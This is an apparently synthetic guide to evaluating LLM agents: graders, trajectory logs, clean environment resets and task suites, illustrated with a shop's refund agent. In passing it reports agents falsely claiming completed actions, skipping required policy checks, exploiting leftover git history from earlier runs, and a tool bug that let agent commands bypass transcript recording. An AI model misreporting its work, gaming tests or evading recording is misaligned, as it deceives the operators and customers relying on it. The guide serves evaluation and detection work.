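# Building graders and evaluating trajectories for LLM agents

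## What is tested when an agent is tested

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a goal by calling tools in a loop. The model receives an instruction, requests an action such as a database query or a file edit, and uses the result, returned as text, to choose its next action. This continues until the task is done or the agent reaches a limit. Companies use agents to answer customers, fix software, operate websites and write reports. To evaluate an agent, a team gives it tasks in a controlled environment, records what it does and scores each attempt by a rule set in advance.

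### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds. A customer paid $89 for a kettle ($64) and a set of mugs ($25). The kettle arrived cracked, and the customer writes to ask for a refund. The agent must verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the refund policy, check that the kettle qualifies (delivered within the last 30 days and not already refunded), refund $64 and reply.

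That is one task. A task consists of a starting state (the account, the order, the policy document), an instruction (the customer's message) and a definition of success (one refund of $64, issued according to the rules, and a truthful reply). A set of tasks is a suite, and the shop's suite would also include customers whose 30 days have run out. One attempt by the agent at a task is a run, which some papers call a "trial" or "rollout". The trajectory is the ordered record of the run: messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may write "Your flight has been booked" in the trajectory, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader is any procedure that scores a run.

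Two layers of software surround the model. The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools and control code that turn the model into an agent. The evaluation harness sets up the environment, runs the agent on the tasks, records the runs and applies the graders. Many authors call the scaffold an "agent harness", or just a "harness", so "harness" can refer to either layer, depending on the paper. The evaluation harness also stores a log for each run, containing the trajectory, configuration, environment state, costs and grades. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the log should also include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because grading is often a source of error too.

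An agent's score reflects the model and scaffold together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standardized scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. It is less clear how much of such a gap the scaffold causes. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three scaffolds on 45 hard coding tasks, then reran the same combinations unchanged. At the median, swapping the scaffold changed the result on about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same combination. Some pairings did show real effects, but in opposite directions. One scaffold trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. For the shop, this means testing the model inside the scaffold that will serve its customers, since a score from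 another scaffold may not carry over.

### Why an answer key is not enough

Testing an agent is very different from testing a language model on arithmetic. For arithmetic, an evaluator needs a list of questions and an answer key. Each question is independent of the others, and the evaluator can grade it with one comparison between the model's reply and the key, without any other evidence.

Later steps in a run take their inputs from earlier ones. If the support agent opens the wrong order, it may then read the right policy, apply it correctly and refund the right amount for another customer's kettle. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent reported steps of a flight booking without evidence from the page that they had happened. It then turned this unsupported claim into two real Google Calendar events with the reservation number,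 flight times and "confirmed" status.

The evaluator has to grade the agent's effect on its environment rather than a piece of text. A refund, for example, is a change in a database, so the evaluator has to check the database. That change persists, so if the harness runs the task again on the same data, the order will already have been refunded and the agent should decline the request.

An agent can also do the job well in several ways. It can read the policy before or after it looks up the order and serve the customer equally well. Sometimes more than one end state is defensible. Much of the evidence on this comes from tau-bench and its successor tau2-bench, in which one model plays a customer and the agent under test works with a company's database and written policy. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a tau2-bench flight task by finding a loophole in the policy that gave the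 user a better result than the expected answer did. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks in which the reference answer is not the only correct one. The maintainers revised all seven in a later release but did not change the policy text. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite expected answers, one allowing a workaround and the other disallowing it.

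Finally, the same agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran models in two scaffolds ten times each on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which should remove chance from the model's choice of words. Trajectories often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then developed into different strategies. Scores on a single task can vary more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, three runs of one model on one task scored from 0 to 0.679, though the environment started from an identical state each time. This variation is the reason for running every task several times and reporting measures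 such as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed.

### Three runs of the refund task

Here are three ways the kettle case might go. In each of them the customer really is entitled to the $64.

| | Final message | Refund in the database | Eligibility check in the trajectory | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run one | "I've refunded $64" | $64 | Yes | Pass |
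| Run two | "I've refunded $64" | None | Yes | Fail |
| Run three | "I've refunded $64" | $64 | No | Fail |

A grader that checks only the final message passes all three runs. Run two needs an outcome check that queries the database to see whether the refund exists.

Run two is a common kind of failure. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it false success and measured how often it occurred in 9,876 published tau2-bench trajectories from eight model families. Among the failed runs in the airline and retail tasks, 45 to 48% ended with the agent claiming to have completed something it had not. Advani classified the closing messages by matching phrases such as "has been processed". This method is crude, but human labels agreed with it on 91.5% of a sample of 200. The rate ranged from 13% to 79% of failures across models. In the telecom tasks it was only 3%, possibly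 because the simulated customer can check the state independently, though Advani points out that one such domain is not enough to confirm this.

An outcome check can't distinguish run three from run one, because both leave the database in the same state. Only the trajectory shows that the agent paid the customer without checking whether it should. The customer got the right amount this time, but an agent that skips the check will just as readily pay the customer who writes in on day 45. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar argument against the "a win is a win" objection, saying that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice and that one lucky success is a poor predictor.

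*PolicyGuide* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often cases like run three occur. In runs that a plain tool-calling agent passed, 25.4% of the state-changing calls in the airline tasks and 47.6% in retail lacked at least one lookup that the policy's rules required beforehand. In an earlier study of the airline tasks, Rabinovich and colleagues put hidden policy violations at 8 to 17% of such calls, so the rate depends on the agent and on how the policy is turned into rules.

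Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, report a much larger problem. They had GPT-5 examine tau-bench runs by three models and found that 27 to 78% of the successes were "corrupt", meaning that the agent reached the right end state but did something wrong on the way. Errors that count include skipping a check, misstating a policy and leaving a customer's question unanswered. The flags seem accurate, since the researchers reviewed all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed 93.8 to 95.2% of them, depending on the model.

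A grader need not prescribe every step. Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Some rules also matter more than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for broken rules in runs with a perfect tau2-bench score. In some, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which a shop may not care about. In others, it did arithmetic without the calculator tool that the policy required. For the refund task, a sensible trajectory check requires verification and an eligibility check before the refund is issued, and lets the agent do the other steps in any order.

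### Code, model and human graders

A code grader is a program. It can query the refunds table to confirm that there is exactly one new row, for this order and for $64, or search the trajectory for a call to the eligibility tool. It costs almost nothing, gives the same answer every time and is easy to debug. But it rejects good work that its programmer did not anticipate, and it cannot assess whether the reply was clear or kind.

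A model grader is a language model given a prompt and a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. Model graders can grade free text and thousands of runs, but each verdict requires a model call and may change if the grader is run again. The verdicts shouldn't be trusted until they have been compared with those of human graders. Human judgment is the usual standard, but it is slow and expensive, especially if the task needs a specialist. Anthropic recommends using code where it works, models where it doesn't, and people sparingly, to check the other two.

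Teams that run agents rely on human review far more than this advice suggests. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners with agents in production or pilot use. Of the 31 who answered the question on evaluation methods, 74% used human review, 52% used model graders and 42% used rules in code. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by a company that sells agent tooling, reports 59.8% for human review and 53.3% for model graders. Pan and colleagues suggest that code is used least because many real tasks offer no quick automatic signal of success. A team running an insurance agent, for example, may learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delayed approval. Refunds are easier to check with code because most of what matters is recorded in a database.

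The three kinds of grader can give different results for the same run. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation against policy. A comparison of database states fails the run, but a model grader that reads the conversation, which ends politely, passes it. Over 2,160 tau2-bench runs, the two methods agreed only 56.2% of the time, although the model grader repeated its own verdict in 98.2% of cases. A team that replaces a state check with a model grader to save effort is therefore measuring something different, and cannot detect the change from the consistency of the new scores.

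### Combining the grades

Most tasks need more than one grader. The sample refund task in Anthropic's guide has four: a rubric for the tone and clarity of the reply, a state check on the ticket and the refund, a list of required tool calls, and a cap of ten turns. The evaluation then has to combine their results into a verdict.

The strictest rule is that all must pass. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents with incomplete instructions, counts a run as a success only if completion and compliance both hold. Cao and colleagues write the same idea as a product:

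U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × … × I₆

U is 1 if the benchmark counts the run as a success. Each I covers one of six criteria, such as following the policy or reporting data truthfully, and is 1 if the run has no violations. If any of these values is 0, the whole product is 0. On the retail tasks, this rule lowered GPT-5's score from 0.79 to 0.58 and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 0.61 to 0.27. Mistral-Large-3 dropped from 0.68 to 0.16, which put it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, so the choice of rule could change which of those two models a team buys.

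When a run must pass every grader, a mistake by any one of them can fail a good run. If five graders each wrongly fail 3% of good runs, independently of one another, about 14% of good runs fail (1 − 0.97⁵). *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a tau2-bench run in which the database matched the reference and all five expected actions were correct. The user had asked what the remaining flights cost, and the agent correctly answered $708. The run failed because a text check required the reply to contain "1628".

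A weighted sum is more lenient and sometimes passes a run that should fail. Suppose the outcome counts for 0.5, the required checks for 0.2 and the reply for 0.3, with a pass mark of 0.75. Run two fails with at most 0.5, made up of 0.2 for its checks and up to 0.3 for a courteous but false reply. Run three skips the required checks but still passes with 0.8, which the trajectory check was meant to prevent. Weights are useful for diagnosis, because partial credit shows that an agent that verifies the customer and finds the problem but never issues the refund is closer to working than one that gives up at once.

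For the refund agent, a mix of required conditions and scored qualities seems best. The agent must issue the right refund, check identity and eligibility, and reply truthfully, and good tone can't make up for failing any of these. If it meets them all, it earns points for tone and brevity. Whoever is responsible for the shop's money should decide which criteria are required.

### The order of work

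The shop's team begins by recording runs in full and resetting the database to the same starting state before each one. It then chooses tasks and defines success for each. Next it writes code graders for everything a program can check. After that, it writes the rubric and prompt for a model grader and decides how much of the run to give that model. People score a sample of the same runs to find out how often the graders pass bad work and fail good work. The team then reads runs, including high-scoring ones, to check whether the agent has found a shortcut or the task is broken. Comparing a new version of the agent with the old one is worthwhile only after these steps. Choosing between an existing framework and the team's own code is easier once the team knows what it has to record and grade, though the question may come up on the first day.

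## Recording runs and resetting the environment

A log is complete enough when a person who never saw the run can work out what the agent knew, what it did and why it passed or failed. The team can't fill gaps later by running the task again, because the agent may behave differently. Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs (everything the agent receives before it acts), execution (the loop of model calls and tool results) and outputs (the final submission and its grading). The table below divides the refund agent's log this way and lists, for each item, a question that the shop could not answer without it.

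| Part | What to store | A question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full instructions, including the system prompt | Did the agent ignore the 30-day rule, or did its prompt leave the rule out? |
| | Tool definitions | Did the refund tool expect dollars or cents? |
| | Versions of the model, scaffold, task and tools | Did the score fall because of the new prompt or a new model? |
| | Starting state | Had someone already refunded the kettle? |
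| Execution | Every model call, with any visible reasoning | At which step did the run first go wrong? |
| | Every tool call, with its arguments and full result | Did the agent open the wrong order, or did the lookup return the wrong one? |
| | Errors and retries | Did the agent give up, or was the payment service down? |
| | Limits reached | Did the agent finish, or did the harness stop it? |
| | Tokens, cost and time | Is the new version better, or does it just spend three times as much? |
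| Outputs | Final state | Does the refund exist, and did anything else change? |
| | The grader's input, rubric and verdict | Was the reply untruthful, or did the grader never receive the tool results? |

Inputs can be hard to collect because they come from several sources. The task supplies the customer's message, the scaffold adds tools and stop conditions, and the model's provider may add a system prompt. The safest method is to save each request exactly as it went to the model. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does this for only some calls by default. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, it keeps the raw request and response for the first few calls to each model and for every call that fails, and a setting extends this to all calls. Refund runs are short, so the shop can save every request and response.

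Tool results, including error messages, need the same care. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a problem with AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Its error messages contained file paths with folder names such as "/benchmark/", which revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. Researchers discovered this only later. A log that recorded each error only as "tool failed" would have hidden these paths.

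### A run as a trace of spans

Engineers usually store this kind of record as a trace, which is a tree of spans. Each span records one operation, with its start and end times, its identifier and its parent's identifier. The run is the outermost span, and the model calls and tool calls are spans inside it. Here is a shortened, invented record of run one, the good refund run.

```
run refund-017, attempt 3                                         19.6 s
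├─ reset_environment  snapshot shop-v12, clock set to 14 March     3.0 s
├─ invoke_agent refund-agent                                      14.6 s
│  ├─ chat  1,900 tokens in, 40 out                                2.1 s
│  ├─ execute_tool verify_identity    C-311 -> verified            0.3 s
│  ├─ chat  2,050 in, 55 out                                       1.9 s
│  ├─ execute_tool get_order   A-5520 -> kettle $64, mugs $25      0.2 s
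│  ├─ execute_tool read_policy        -> policy v7                 0.1 s
│  ├─ chat  3,400 in, 45 out                                       2.4 s
│  ├─ execute_tool check_eligibility  kettle -> eligible           0.2 s
│  ├─ chat  3,520 in, 50 out                                       1.8 s
│  ├─ execute_tool issue_refund       kettle, $64 -> R-88          3.0 s
│  │  ├─ POST /refunds    error 503                                0.4 s
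│  │  ├─ wait before retry                                         2.0 s
│  │  └─ POST /refunds    created R-88                             0.6 s
│  └─ chat  3,640 in, 70 out: "I've refunded $64"                  2.6 s
├─ read_final_state   one new refund: A-5520, $64                  0.1 s
├─ grade refund_row        code, pass                              0.1 s
├─ grade required_checks   code, pass                              0.1 s
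└─ grade reply             model, rubric v3, pass                  1.7 s
```

At the refund step, the nesting shows that the agent asked for one refund and the tool's code sent the request twice. The code retried because the payment service returned an error the first time. In a flat list of requests, the agent could appear to be trying to pay the customer twice. The final state contains only one new refund, so the retry did no harm.

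The tree also shows why logs grow quickly. Each model call resends the whole conversation, so the five calls used 14,510 input tokens in total, although the final conversation is only about 3,700 tokens long. If the log stores every request in full, its size grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the file more efficiently. UK AISI reports that logs of typical agent benchmarks shrank by a factor of ten.

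Traces can break where the agent calls another system. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) describes the usual fault, in which the agent produces one trace, the tool server produces another, and nothing links them. Passing the trace's identifier with each request fixes this by nesting the server's span under the agent's. The shop could then see whether a missing refund request ever reached the server.

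### Three shared formats

A team can use existing field names instead of inventing its own. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes monitoring data, has generative AI conventions for monitoring live systems. Inspect has a log format for evaluations, and Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, publishes the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) for exchanging trajectories between tools. The three differ in content because they grew out of these different jobs.

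| | OpenTelemetry conventions | Inspect log | ATIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | A span | A whole evaluation, with its runs | One trajectory, as numbered steps |
| Messages and instructions | Only if the team turns them on | Yes | Yes |
| Tokens and time | Yes | Yes, with waiting time separated | Tokens, cost and a timestamp per step |
| Final state | No standard field | A field for state at the end of the run | No standard field |
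| Grades | An optional event with a score and label | Yes, with a history of corrections | In separate Harbor files |

The most important difference is what the first format records by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover the agent's name and version, the model requested, the model that answered, token counts and the type of any error. But the system instructions and messages are "Opt-In", and instrumentation should record tool arguments and results only where privacy policy permits. With the default settings, the shop could see that the agent called the eligibility tool but not which order it checked. The shop couldn't grade a refund from that record, though it may be enough to find a slow service.

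These conventions are also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they were still marked "Development" and had no official release by August 21. The field for the model's provider has already changed from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name misses newer traces. The shop should store the version of the conventions with every trace.

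Inspect's log format is the closest to the list at the start of this section. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* documents fields for the task's version, the installed packages, the sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent works) and the code revision, with a flag for uncommitted changes. Without that flag, the revision in the log could differ from the code that ran. The log also records each run's errors, retries, limits and scores. If someone corrects a score, Inspect keeps the old value and records the editor's name and reason. A command can also repeat an evaluation using the configuration in its log.

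Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* is simpler and easier to move between agents. It defines a step with a source (user, agent or system), a message, optional reasoning, tool calls, observations and token counts. Harbor's documentation describes version 1.4, but NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* covers an exporter for version 1.7, which can place the trajectories of sub-agents inside the parent's file. The grade is stored separately from the trajectory. Transluce, a research lab whose log viewer imports these files, lists separate folders and files for the agent, the verifier, the configuration and the result.

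Converting between formats can lose information. According to Harbor's *Loading trajectories*, when Harbor loads an ATIF file into another agent, it may omit system messages, non-text content and details specific to the original agent. Letta, a company that builds agents with memory, deliberately removes more. In Letta's *Trajectory* (2026), a set of Claude Code sessions took 951,115 tokens in the original format, 835,187 in ATIF and 170,934 in Letta's format, which truncates long tool results by default. This shorter version is convenient to read, but a truncated tool result could be missing the delivery date that decides a refund. The shop should therefore keep the original log and derive shorter copies from it.

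### A clean start for every run

Anthropic recommends starting each run from a clean environment, because leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can affect the next run. A run affected in this way doesn't test what it was meant to test, even if its log is complete. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history left by earlier runs. Git stores successive versions of a project's files, so its history can show a later agent how an earlier one approached the same task. Leftover state can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and running the task more times would not remove the error. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks the git history affected or by how much.

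Shared state also distorts measures of repeated runs, such as pass^k. If ten runs share a machine that runs out of memory, all ten may fail for that reason, and the result won't measure the agent's reliability.

For the refund agent, a clean start means restoring the database from a saved copy, creating a new container for any files, and clearing caches and the agent's memory before each run. Otherwise, a note left by one run on the customer's account saying "refund approved" would help the next run, as the git history helped Claude. The harness can compute a checksum of the restored database and log it, which makes an incomplete reset easy to detect.

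The saved data should have fixed identifiers and realistic clutter, such as a second customer with a similar name and an old order for the same kettle. The harness should also keep the time since delivery the same in every run, either by setting the clock to a fixed date or by generating delivery dates relative to the start of the run. Otherwise, if the kettle arrived on March 2, a request that the agent should approve in March becomes one it should refuse in April.

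Tools are part of the environment too. A new description for the refund tool may change when the model calls it, even if the tool's code stays the same. The team should version the tools and their descriptions and change them deliberately, rather than use whatever is in production at the time of the run.

Outside services are harder to reset because the shop doesn't own the payment provider or the courier. Test runs shouldn't send real money or real emails, so the team needs a simulation of each service. A stub that always returns "success" is too simple. If the agent issues a refund and then looks up the order, the simulation should show the refund, and if the agent sends an invalid amount, it should return the same error as the real service. The simulation also has to return to its starting state between runs. The team can check it by sending the same requests to the simulation and to the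 provider's test system and comparing the responses, since any difference might let the agent learn behavior that passes the test but fails with customers.

Restoring a trajectory doesn't restore the environment. Harbor can load an earlier conversation into an agent, but this doesn't bring back the files in the sandbox. A team that wants to restart a failed run from an intermediate step needs a snapshot of the environment taken at that step.

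The recorder should be out of the agent's reach. In October 2026, UK AISI fixed a bug in Inspect that let agent commands bypass transcript recording. If the tool server keeps a second record, it can be compared with the trajectory.

### Separating infrastructure faults from agent errors

Suppose the shop runs its suite and gets 150 passes, 30 failures and 20 runs in which the simulated payment service crashed. If the harness counts the crashes as failures, the agent scores 75%. If it drops them, the agent scores 83%. The log needs separate fields for how the run ended and what grade it received, so that readers can tell crashes from the agent's failures.

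Inspect treats an exception during scoring as an error in the run, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. The policy distinguishes temporary faults, such as a network interruption or a dead container, from defects, such as a broken environment or a missing reference answer. A retry may fix a temporary fault but won't fix a defect. Inspect can also score a run that ended in an error, and the log then keeps both the error and the score, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*.

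Dropping faulty runs is the simplest policy, and Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs when they prepared their logs for analysis. But it can bias the score. Long runs are more likely to hit a fault, and difficult tasks tend to produce long runs, so the remaining sample may be too easy. It is better for the shop to rerun the 20 tasks from a clean start and keep the original attempts in the log. The decision to rerun should depend only on the fault, because otherwise someone will be tempted to rerun the failures and keep the lucky passes.

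Some errors that look like infrastructure faults are the agent's, such as when it sends "sixty-four" where the refund tool requires a number. A payment service timeout is an infrastructure fault, but the agent is still responsible for how it responds. If it tells the customer that the refund went through, it has made a false report, whatever caused the timeout. A team that wants to test this should deliberately add the timeout to the task and expect an honest reply.

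Runs that end at a limit need their own label, separate from crashes and completed runs. A run that reaches its token limit counts as a failure under that limit, but the same agent might pass with a higher one. Kirgis and colleagues cite benchmark results in which small gains in efficiency made large differences to accuracy because timeouts were cutting runs short.

Time limits can also mix the two kinds of problem. If 50 runs share one model service, some will spend minutes waiting. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* therefore distinguishes clock time from working time, which excludes waiting for rate limits, retries and shared resources. In the sample trace, the agent took 14.6 seconds of clock time but 12.6 seconds of working time, which leaves out the wait before the retry. The shop should store both, because working time is fairer for comparing two agents and clock time is closer to what a customer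 experiences.

### Personal data and hidden reasoning

A full refund log may contain a customer's name, address, purchase history and anything else they wrote. For test runs, the easiest way to avoid exposing real customers' information is to use invented customers. The team can then record everything and share the logs with the people and models that grade them.

Logs from real customers need more protection, so OpenTelemetry's privacy-friendly defaults make sense for them. According to Greptime, the conventions offer three choices: leave the content out, attach it to the spans, or store it elsewhere with a reference in the trace. Anyone with access to the traces can read content attached to the spans. Separate storage can have its own access rules and deletion dates, and the conventions recommend it for sensitive data or large volumes. Wang advises teams to write a policy before they turn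 on content capture, covering what to filter, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who can retrieve it. For the shop, the rule on where data may go also covers the provider of any model grader.

Masking personal data can remove evidence that a grader needs. If a filter removes every number, it removes the $64 along with the phone number. If it replaces every name with "customer", a grader can't see that the agent opened the wrong person's order. Replacing each customer's name with a unique, consistent ID, such as C-311, works better. The shop can delete the conversation after a set period and keep the grade, the versions and the token counts, but then it can't regrade that run with a better rubric.

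The log may also lack some or all of the model's reasoning. Many models reason before they answer, and the provider may return that reasoning in full, as a summary, in encrypted form or not at all. Letta's format includes reasoning only "when the harness exposes it" and discards encrypted blocks. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, so a trace may show that a model used 2,000 reasoning tokens on a decision but contain none of the text. The log should label the reasoning as full, summarized, encrypted or missing. Otherwise a reviewer may mistake a summary for the full text, or take an empty field to mean that the model didn't reason.

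Kirgis and colleagues consider reasoning especially valuable because it often shows an agent's intentions before the agent acts. The refund agent's reasoning might show that it skipped the eligibility check deliberately. But the shop doesn't need the reasoning to reach its verdict on run three, because it can see from the tool calls that the check is missing, even if it never receives the model's reasoning.

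## Choosing tasks and defining success

Once the team records full runs, it can find out how its agent fails and build tasks from those failures. Anthropic suggests starting with the checks people already do by hand before a release, then going through the bug tracker and support queue, prioritizing the failures that hurt users most. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes an evaluation suite at Descript, a video-editing company. The suite replays real users' projects and changes in response to signs of user dissatisfaction.

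Complaints are a biased source, however. A customer who receives a refund by mistake has no reason to complain, so the shop should also read a random sample of runs.

### From failures to tasks

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, sets out a procedure for this reading. Someone who knows the customers reads each run and writes a free-text note on whatever went wrong. The note covers the first failure, because an early mistake often causes the later ones. If the agent opened the wrong order and then refunded the wrong amount, the note is "opened the wrong order". The reader also notes problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a missing tracking link, and leaves the search for causes until later.

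After a reviewer has read about 30 runs, a language model can search the rest for similar failures, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Using the model sooner may bias the reviewer toward its suggestions. The reviewer keeps reading until new runs stop revealing new kinds of failure, and hamel.dev recommends reading at least 100 runs in all.

The reader then groups the notes by failure type and counts the notes in each group. A language model can propose the groups, but it may merge problems that need different fixes, for example by filing "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues".

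Suppose the shop reads 60 random runs and 40 runs that led to complaints or bug reports. These counts are invented:

| Failure type | Random runs (of 60) | Reported runs (of 40) | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded without checking eligibility | 5 | 0 | Writes 10 tasks |
| Claimed a refund that doesn't exist | 1 | 9 | Writes 6 tasks |
| Refused a customer who qualified | 2 | 8 | Writes 6 tasks |
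| Refunded the whole order, not one item | 2 | 1 | Writes 4 tasks |
| Didn't say when the money would arrive | 6 | 5 | Changes the prompt first |

Only the random runs show how common a failure is. The agent skipped the check in about 8% of them, yet nobody reported it. The false claim is rare, but it gets six tasks because it leaves a customer wrongly believing they were refunded. The most frequent failure is leaving out the arrival date, but it gets no tasks because nobody had told the agent to mention the date. hamel.dev advises fixing such gaps in the instructions before building graders for them. Four ordinary refunds that the agent already handles well bring the suite to 30 tasks.

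Each task should be the simplest test that still reproduces the failure. If the agent misstates the returns policy in its fourth message, the team can ask the policy question alone. If the answer is still wrong, the earlier conversation isn't the cause and the task doesn't need it.

The team may also be wrong about what triggers a failure. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tests this with "sibling tasks", which keep the suspected trigger and change everything else. If the shop thinks payment timeouts cause the false claims, it can write tasks where the payment still times out but the order is different, such as a toaster bought by another customer for a larger sum. If the agent reports the outcome honestly in all of them, the timeout probably wasn't the trigger.

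A shop that has no customers yet can test its agent on made-up customer messages. hamel.dev recommends choosing a few dimensions, such as the item, the days since delivery and the customer's mood, and having a model write a message for each combination of values. These messages can expose failures, but they can't show how often real customers would encounter them.

### The size of a first suite

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small suite can detect. If a new prompt raises the pass rate on 30 tasks from 40% to 80%, 12 more tasks pass. A rise from 90% to 92% is less than one task, so detecting small improvements in a mature agent requires a larger suite.

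The advice to read 100 runs doesn't conflict with this, since reading a run once is different from maintaining a task and running it after every change. According to hamel.dev, the set of repeated tasks will probably grow to 100 or more as well.

The two guides disagree about whether to write tasks before the agent can do the work. Anthropic favors it because writing tasks forces a team to decide what success means, and two engineers can read the same specification differently. hamel.dev generally opposes it because nobody can predict how a language model will fail, and teams waste effort on errors they only imagined. But it makes an exception for specific constraints known in advance. The 30-day rule is one of these, so the shop can write tasks for it on the first day. The shop will learn more about confusing replies by reading them than by writing tasks in advance.

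### Clear tasks and reference solutions

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict on a run and could pass the task themselves. Suppose the kettle arrived exactly 30 days ago. One expert counts the day of delivery and refuses the refund, while the other doesn't count it and approves the refund. The shop must clarify the rule or move the date. For most small and medium-sized companies, hamel.dev recommends a single expert with the final say on quality. The two approaches are compatible, because a second expert can expose an ambiguity and the one with the final say can settle it.

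The agent also needs to know everything the grader will check. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for it at a particular path, a capable agent can fail because it saved a working script somewhere else.

A reference solution is a known answer that passes every grader. In the kettle example, it is a script that carries out every step of a correct refund. If the script fails, the task or the graders are faulty. Anthropic adds that when a frontier model never passes a task over many runs, the task is usually broken.

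*τ²-Bench* (2025) automates this check for its telecom tasks. Each task combines small problems, each with code to create the fault, repair it and test the result. The software confirms that the task fails before the repairs and passes after all of them. The researchers generated 2,285 tasks from 15 groups of problems and kept 114.

Confirming that an unsolved task fails catches graders that would pass an idle agent. The shop has to adapt this check for customers who don't qualify, since doing nothing leaves their records in the correct state. Those tasks should also require an eligibility check and a reply that explains the refusal. A reference solution proves only that one route passes, so the graders may still reject other valid routes, as audits of published benchmarks have found.

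### Cases where the agent should refuse

If every customer in the suite qualifies for a refund, an agent that refunds everyone gets a perfect score. A team that keeps tuning its prompt against such a suite will push the agent toward refunding everyone.

If Anthropic had tested only whether Claude.ai searched the web when it should, it could have ended up with a model that searched for almost everything. The team therefore wrote queries that need a search, such as the weather, and queries that don't, such as "who founded Apple?" Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

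The shop can write its tasks in pairs that differ in one fact, such as whether the kettle arrived 12 or 45 days ago, whether the customer has already received a refund, or whether the person writing passes the identity check. It should report the results for the two sides separately. With 20 customers who qualify for a refund and 10 who don't, an agent that always pays scores 67% overall, which looks like mediocre work even though the agent never checks who qualifies. For the similar problem of when a model should decline to answer, hamel.dev suggests roughly equal numbers on each side, with variety and difficulty mattering more than the exact ratio.

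### New abilities and old ones

Anthropic separates capability evals, which measure new abilities, from regression evals, which guard existing behavior. Capability suites should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement, while regression suites should stay near 100% so that any drop signals a fault. According to Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, which builds on a talk by Anthropic's Marius Buleandra, most teams start with regression tasks because they can draw them from customer incidents.

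A combined score can hide changes in both suites. Suppose the shop has 20 regression tasks and 10 ability tasks, such as refunds split between a card and a gift voucher. A new version passes 18 regression tasks instead of 20, and 4 ability tasks instead of 2. The total is 22 both times, even though the agent now fails two tasks it used to pass.

A task moves from the ability suite to the regression suite once the agent passes it reliably. Anthropic gives no cutoff, but the shop could require ten passes out of ten on two successive versions. A task that the agent passes 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of ten straight passes (0.9¹⁰), so this rule holds back most tasks that still fail occasionally.

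As scores on an ability suite approach 100%, the suite stops showing improvement. Qodo, a code-review startup, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-step coding tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks, so it built new agent tests. When a regression task always passes, hamel.dev advises running it less often or retiring it, unless it takes few resources to run or guards against a serious failure. The shop, for example, can check the refunds table after every change and run a model grader for tone once a week.

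### Simulated customers

Some tasks need a conversation, so someone has to answer when the agent asks for something like an order number. In tau2-bench, a model plays the customer, using private instructions on who the customer is, what they know and what they want. The agent's score then depends partly on how that model behaves.

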